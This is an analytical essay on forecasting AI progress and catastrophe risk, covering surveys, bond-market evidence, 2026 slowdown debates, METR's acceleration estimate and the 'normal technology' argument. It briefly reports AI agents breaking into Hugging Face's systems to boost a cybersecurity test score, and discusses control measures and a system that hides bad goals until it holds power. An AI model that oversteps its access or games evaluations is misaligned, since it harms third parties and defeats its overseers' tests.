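The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether well-informed people who disagree about humanity's survival can persuade each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022, so it finished just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast alone, then debated online in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

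The experts and superforecasters heard each other's arguments at length but barely changed their forecasts. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Given that exchange, missing information probably explains little of the gap. The groups may have differed mainly in how much weight to give the past, which contains no extinctions of this kind, and how much to give theories about a new technology. MacAskill and his critics disagree about much the same thing.

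The institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the results AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
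| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts assigned each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the results were independent. A single surge in AI ability produced all four, so a factor of about 4 is more accurate.

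Forecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology, carbon removal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

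Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how much extinction risk they saw, so it did not show whose views on that risk to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Waiting to see whether humanity survives would hardly help either. The superforecasters gave survival to 2100 a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a Bayes factor of only 1.03.

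### What experts and researchers expect now

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading conferences and journals. Their median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

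The wording of the question changed the answers much more than a year of progress did. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2116, seven decades later than when they asked about tasks. The two answers should have been similar, since an occupation is a set of tasks. We can't learn much about the world from a forecast that depends so heavily on wording.

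Some of the same researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Estimates also depend on who is asked, and people who came to a Harvard event about the risk gave a mean of 50.5% before it began.

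The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel survey, from April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of 2065 or later. Combining these figures as if they were one person's forecast gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, 2047. These experts may well think the period of AI development is pivotal, but they can't say which decade it will fall in.

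The panel also rates AI on a ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, farming 9 and the rise of humans 10. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts give AI a 35% chance of matching electricity by 2040, a 24% chance of matching farming and an 11% chance of matching the rise of humans. Over the nine months since summer 2025, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the 264 people who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

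That is a modest shift, while a forecaster would expect a sharp one as a pivotal period unfolds. It is also in the same direction as the researchers' shift between 2022 and 2023, which is a reason for suspicion. Good forecasters should be as likely to revise up as down, so a group that keeps revising in one direction is probably reacting too slowly to the news.

Some of the panel's answers concern who will hold power, which matters for lock-in. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently authoritarian, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then. Such changes might not be permanent, and the panel was not asked whether they would be.

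### Underestimating AI

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

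Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, to have $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

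Forecasters' most striking misses have been in mathematics. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of this happening within the year. Alexander lists that figure among their underestimates.

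Some forecasters have done well, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey from the start of that year. The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a test of computer use (60%, against a result of 72.6%) and one of hacking (62% against 82%). According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they also underestimated revenue but overestimated public attention to AI. These forecasters had chosen to take part, and as a group they expected AI to be better than people at every mental task by 2030, so they were bolder than most experts.

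Alexander describes two explanations for the misses. One is that AI abilities tend to improve together, so five years of low forecasts may amount to one mistake, which need not recur. The other is that good forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, which may work badly for AI. People who trusted a big theory about more computing power did better. If the second explanation is right, it weakens arguments that start from base rates, including MacAskill's prior. But the method could still work for questions about civilisations even if it fails to predict AI test scores.

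Forecasters can also underestimate what AI can do without underestimating its effects on the world. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who said AI would improve very quickly were right, which makes it more puzzling that rapid growth, mass job losses and upheaval in daily life have not yet followed. Similarly, an older analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

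Forecasts of consequences are also much harder to score than forecasts of test results. Test results arrive within months, whereas effects on wages or governments take years to appear and have many causes. Conditional forecasts are harder still, because only one of the conditions comes true. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, nobody will know whether 2% was a good estimate for the slow scenario.

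The experts' record of forecasting AI abilities still has some bearing on risk. The panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Someone who gave the slow scenario an 80% chance and the rapid one 20% would therefore estimate the overall risk at 3.6%. If Todd's results persuaded them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their estimate would rise to 6.8%. But both estimates depend on the panel's 2% and 10%, and the experts' record of forecasting test scores doesn't show that those figures are reliable.

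### How accuracy falls with distance

Most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from questions that resolve within a year. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described by the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill extended people's range about fivefold, but a century is more than 120 times as long as 300 days.

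The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified superforecasters. He and his colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as the forecasts looked further ahead.

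Alexander calls a study of 25-year forecasts the field's "lone bright spot". The study is of limited use for judging AI because Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Countries rarely acquire nuclear weapons, for example, so a forecaster can do well by expecting little change, but anyone who calls a period pivotal is predicting that that approach will stop working.

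### What interest rates show

Investors lose money if they are wrong about the future, so some economists treat market prices as a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to bring explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less money on offer, borrowers have to pay more for it. A standard approximation is:

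real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth rate

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, the rate is 3% when growth is 2%, and would be 31% if growth were 30%. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

When Chow and colleagues first proposed the test, long-term real rates were low. They thought this meant either that AI was unlikely to transform the world in the next 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the 30-year US real rate, then 1.6%, as evidence against early AGI.

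The rate has risen a lot since then. *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026) reports that the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026. CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* puts it at about 3% in August, an 18-year high.

Basil Halperin, one of the economists who proposed the test, concluded in March 2026 that markets were not expecting explosive growth of around 30% a year within the next decade, and perhaps not within two (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). The interest rate was then 2.75%, which he called high but within historical norms. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5%.

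The test is also poor at detecting outcomes that investors think possible but unlikely. A bond that pays in 30 years is worth almost nothing to someone who will be dead by then, or so rich that the payment hardly matters. If investors assign probability p to one of these outcomes, the bond's price falls by about that fraction, and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield, and a 50% chance adds 2.3. So a real rate of 3% is strong evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation, but it is compatible with a risk that would alarm most people.

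Other causes can easily hide a change of that size. Much of the rise since 2021 has more ordinary causes, so applying the formula to all of it would overstate the chance of extinction or unlimited wealth, putting it at two in three. The US central bank stopped buying bonds, which had held yields down. Governments are borrowing heavily, and so are technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sold almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025. That borrowing is a result of AI, but it reflects what a few companies expect to earn, not what most savers expect to happen. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through its effect on growth expectations.

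Studying the days around releases of new AI models should remove some of these other causes. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell after the releases, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. In a simple model, the fall would mean that the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

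It would be odd if impressive new AI models made investors expect less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might shift wealth to people who own shares. People who rely on safe bonds would then expect to be poorer and want to save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents an economic model of this type, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If that model is right, low rates are not evidence against AGI.

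The result also depends on which releases one counts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeated an earlier version of the study and added models that anyone can download. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around the releases of those models, and the combined effect of all the releases was hard to distinguish from zero.

Even if we interpreted interest rates perfectly, we would miss some pivotal outcomes. If a government used AI to make itself permanent while the economy grew at an ordinary 3%, savers would have no particular reason to spend their money now.

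## What the AI period has shown so far

Forecasts and bond prices reflect what people expect from AI, and the events of 2026 show what happens when people try to change its course. A few companies and governments control most of the computing power, money and research that AI development depends on, and they often react to each other within days. But their decisions may have less effect than these quick reactions suggest. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, forecasters estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days.

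### Who can change the course

The group of leading AI developers is small, but its membership can change within months. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch up. By the end of November Google had regained ground with four new versions of its Gemini model, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

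Chinese AI companies are close behind American ones, although they have much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers only six to seven months behind American ones. They keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes smuggling chips or stealing secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

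The American government can therefore affect Chinese AI in two ways. It can restrict access to chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries, but since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required a licence for data centres that supply them with significant computing power this way. The government could also slow the American companies that Chinese ones follow. If American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have roughly six months' less material to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone and lose less of its lead than most people assume.

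Finance links the companies too. In late November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part could spread to others. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. A fall in the bond market could slow several developers at once, whatever their leaders wanted. This supports Tooze's point that the people who seem to be in charge of AI have limited freedom.

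Few people have authority over the largest training runs, so if we count only the number of causes, AI development is less causally dense than the Industrial Revolution was. But the links between those people are unusually strong. As with the 101 voters, such links can make one choice decisive or irrelevant, and AI development shows both effects. Chinese companies copy the leaders, which gives the leaders' choices more weight. American rivals are ready to replace any company that drops out, which makes one company's decision to quit matter less.

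### How quickly one decision leads to another

The debate about slowing AI development moved fast in the second half of 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages supporting the letter.

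On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up with what AI could do. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic employees. Altman soon said that OpenAI would do this too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). When Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals within hours.

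A quick response doesn't prove that one decision caused the other. Altman said in September that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so he might have let evaluators in even without Amodei's essay. The Hugging Face breach may also have pushed both companies toward similar decisions.

President Trump rejected the slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Elon Musk supported the essay but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow down. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. OpenAI nevertheless paused one type of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The headline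 suggests that Meta sped up in the meantime.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay is useful to study because someone has estimated its effect. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than a hundred other employees were moving. Smaller experiments continued.

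The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's decision to wait six weeks before starting training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, or between one and two hours for each day Anthropic waits.

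The figure is so low mainly because a company keeps improving its AI in other ways while it waits. Its researchers keep running small experiments with the help of existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they find. Amodei acknowledged that this research would offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it. In the AI Futures Project's model, this research offsets 93% to 95% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly.

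The estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. The LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) describes two of them in *AI Takeoff*, which builds a variant of the model. In the model, computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress, so investment does not respond to success or failure. AI systems' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing which experiments to run, also improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If this skill is normally distributed among human researchers, that would take an AI from average to about the top one in 700.

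Ronbodkin thinks AI will improve more slowly at one part of research taste, which is judging whether a result that looks good in tests will be valuable in real use. This skill is hard to train because the feedback comes late and is easy to game. If it improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift more than 200 times as large as the estimated effect of Anthropic's delay.

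The estimate of two or three days still has some value even though the date is uncertain. The forecasters compare two runs of the same model, one with the delay and one without, so an error that moves both dates equally cancels out. An error about how much large training runs matter would not cancel out. If small experiments turned out to be a poor substitute for large runs, a six-week delay could push the date back by several weeks.

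A different kind of delay has a much larger effect in the same model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using any significantly stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if a company kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that the same rule would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day rule by about four months. The effect is larger because the wait applies to each new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock still think a waiting period falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because researchers can keep using a model that is only slightly worse.

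These are all measures of time, but a decision can also affect the future in other ways. As an invented example, suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Three days would then lower it by about 0.008 points. If better security during those six weeks lowered the chance by 0.1 points, perhaps by preventing a theft, it would do about twelve times as much good without changing any date. To improve its security, Anthropic has begun training sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. If a hundred people spent the six weeks on such work, they would do more than one person could in eleven years.

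The delay might also influence other companies, or persuade legislators that companies can slow down without losing too much. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is sceptical of the whole episode, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and nobody outside the company can check when the run would otherwise have begun. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, had earlier doubted that the company's calls for a slowdown were genuine. If Anthropic would have waited anyway for ordinary reasons, the decision had even less effect than it does in the model.

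One of the most powerful people in AI thus made a choice that looked like a sacrifice, but it had very little effect on timing. We would expect this if many causes push AI forward and each can make up for the loss of another. It suggests that the period could be pivotal even though single decisions about timing have little influence.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the period is pivotal in this way. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI will transform society over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

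Their first argument is that technologies spread slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Each stage has its own obstacles, and a better method removes only some of them. Electric power made little difference to measured productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power station, because factories were laid out around a single steam engine. Owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers before they gained much from giving each machine its own motor.

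AI is likely to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which an American health-software company sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but an independent study found that it missed two thirds of cases. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious. AI can also learn some skills only through use. Developers of self-driving cars had to collect experience on real roads gradually, because they could not risk releasing a car that was still learning.

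Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that control over an AI depends on its power rather than its intelligence, and that people decide how much power to give it. People who worry about superintelligence often assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would inevitably escape human control. But a company can limit what an AI has access to, monitor it and build in ways of shutting it down, as engineers do with other machines that are faster or stronger than people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They also expect people to trust a system with large tasks only after it has proved reliable in small ones, so developers would probably notice bad goals early.

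This last point is the weakest part of the argument. A system that behaved well during tests, and badly only once it had power, would pass every stage. Competition could also make companies skip stages. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such pressures but think regulators and customers can punish careless companies, at least in industries where accidents are visible.

Their third argument is that society should aim for resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, because nobody can predict every danger. For example, email providers can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, while an AI model asked to write a marketing email usually can't tell whether the sender is honest. The main alternative is to let only a few trusted organisations build powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it would concentrate power, and one stolen model or bad decision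 could affect everyone.

"AI as Normal Technology" made some testable predictions, including that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction now looks doubtful, since an AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. A single contest doesn't show that AI beats the best human teams by a wide margin, but AI has been improving at forecasting relative to people.

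Their larger claims have held up better. Growth and daily life have changed much less than AI test scores, as Hanania observed. The Hugging Face breach shows that companies don't always control their systems, though the response looks like resilience, since it included a pause in training, tighter security and outside evaluators. AI's success in mathematics does not refute their argument, which never depended on slow progress in the laboratory.

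Narayanan and Kapoor have answered critics partly by clarifying what would change their minds. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in late 2025, they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if people built and deployed it in the near future. The two groups still disagree about how soon such a system could arrive and how quickly it could affect the world.

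In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that the second of these matters more than people realise. Among people who are not worried about AI, many now expect AGI within ten years or even five, but think the world will take far longer to change. They could be wrong if AI transforms AI research first. The obstacles that slow AI adoption in hospitals are much weaker inside an AI company, where the staff know the technology well, can adopt a new tool the day it is ready, and seldom endanger anyone with a failed experiment.

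### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing employees and studying results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this figure very uncertain and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

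The estimate relies largely on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

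There are several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. The speed-up also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

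Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says it redacted a majority of the evidence that most informed its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what had caused the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

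In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model gave a far higher figure, saying it made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company need not be moving twelve times as fast, because of the weak-link problem from models of economic growth. If people did 55% of the work twelve times as quickly and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before, the whole process would be only about twice as fast.

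Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. A Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), gives the details. The finding drew on a survey of twelve senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. They also chose the research directions and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

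The two companies' figures differ less than their conclusions do. DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 1.3 times as fast, near the speed-up of 1.4 that METR found across all developers and at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. DeepMind's difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The data were too few or too noisy to show a speed-up of this size, but they don't rule one out. DeepMind attributed the model's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

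At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors and that this was behind the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released more models in the six weeks since the October report, so the facts may have changed. The two statements also had different purposes. The safety report was meant to assess whether research had sped up enough to be dangerous, and a company has some reason to set that bar high. An executive competing with OpenAI and Anthropic has reason to make his company's progress sound impressive. Another six months of data from the index would be more informative than either statement.

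Experts had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

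The evidence suggests that AI is likely speeding up AI research, probably making it between a third faster and twice as fast. This matters less to the debate about whether AI is a normal technology than it may seem, because computers sped up the design of better computers for decades without an explosion. Research that kept getting faster as people did less of it would be new. METR saw no obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

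### Observations that would tell the difference

The table lists results whose likelihood depends on whether this is an ordinary technological transition or a pivotal period. The first is adapted from Cotra, who asks how much progress engineers would make in a year if AI could do all their thinking, measured in years of progress at the old human pace.

| What to observe | Ordinary transition | Pivotal period | By December 2026 |
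|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in batteries, materials and robots once AI can do engineers' thinking | Somewhat faster than before | Decades of progress in a year | No such AI yet |
| AI research as people do less of it | Speeds up, then levels off | Keeps getting faster | Faster at Anthropic, unclear at Google |
| The gap between leaders and followers | Stays at months or shrinks | Grows until nobody can catch up | China six to seven months behind |
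| Serious AI incidents | Do less harm as defences improve | Cause harm that nobody can undo | Damaging, but companies recovered |
| Decisions about who controls AI | Later governments can change them | Nobody can change them | Apparently all still reversible |

The last row matters most because it concerns what the period settles for the long term, while the first two rows measure speed. Very fast progress would make a pivotal period more likely, but a society could become rich in ten years and still be free to change its laws afterward.

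Some of these signs could also appear for other reasons. If Chinese companies fell further behind in 2027, the cause might be the American chip rule rather than an intelligence explosion. A year without a serious incident would be only weak evidence of safety, since the worst outcomes may be rare or come late.

The earliest answer will probably come from the second row, because AI companies adopt their own tools first. Between April and September 2026, the share of DeepMind's code changes that staff left entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. The share will reach 95% in about two years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, or in nearly eight if it keeps rising by the same number of points a month. If it approaches 95% while DeepMind's index rises no faster than it does now, Narayanan and Kapoor will have strong evidence that the real bottlenecks lie elsewhere. If the index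 speeds up each time people hand over more of the work, it will be much harder to call AI a normal technology.

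## What follows for action if the period is pivotal

MacAskill asked whether we live at the hinge of history because he wanted to know when altruists should spend their money. If a better moment is coming, they can invest now and leave a larger sum to the people who will live through it. If the best moment is now, they will miss it by waiting. Researchers face a similar choice between starting work now and training for longer, as do governments between writing rules for AI now and waiting until they understand it better.

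### Spending now or investing

A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. MacAskill adds that if its returns beat world economic growth by one percentage point a year, its share of the economy grows about sevenfold over that time. If civilisation may last for billions of years, waiting two centuries would lose us almost none of the future.

In Trammell's model, the good a philanthropist does depends on how much they spend, how quickly returns diminish, and how influential the time is. A standard way to write this is:

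good done = influence × x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here x is the amount spent and γ measures how quickly returns diminish. If γ is close to 0, twice the money does about twice the good. If γ is 0.5, doing twice the good takes four times the money.

Spending now beats waiting only if today's opportunities are better than later ones by more than the fund would grow in the meantime. The table shows how many times better they need to be if the fund earns 5% a year.

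| Years of waiting | Constant returns | With a 1% yearly chance of losing the fund or the future | With the same risk and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 17,000 | 2,300 | 18 |

The very large figures for long waits depend heavily on the assumption of constant returns. That assumption is reasonable for a small fund in a field where governments spend billions, because the fund's money hardly changes the total, but it is a poor one for a fund that has grown large enough to pay for most of its field. The table also assumes that the interest rate and the risk stay constant, and nobody knows what either will be over the next 50 years.

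Nor does a philanthropist have to spend everything on one date. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the best rate of spending for someone who is the only spender and whose influence never changes:

share to spend each year = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ

The best share of the money to spend each year depends on the interest rate r, the rate δ at which the spender discounts the future, and γ, which measures how quickly extra spending does less good. The discount rate can include the yearly chance of losing the money. With r at 5% and δ at 1%, the best share is 1% a year if γ is 1 and 3% a year if γ is 2. If γ is 0.5, the result is negative, which means that waiting always beats spending and the money never does any good. MacAskill argues that real philanthropists would eventually stop waiting, because people will learn more slowly once they have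 made the main discoveries and because each generation that waits has less of the future left to improve.

Whether a donor should spend on AI safety this year depends partly on how much other donors are spending. In Trammell's model of two funders who support the same cause, the patient funder spends nothing at first and leaves the early work to the impatient one. The impatient funder knows that the patient one will pay later, so it spends sooner than it otherwise would.

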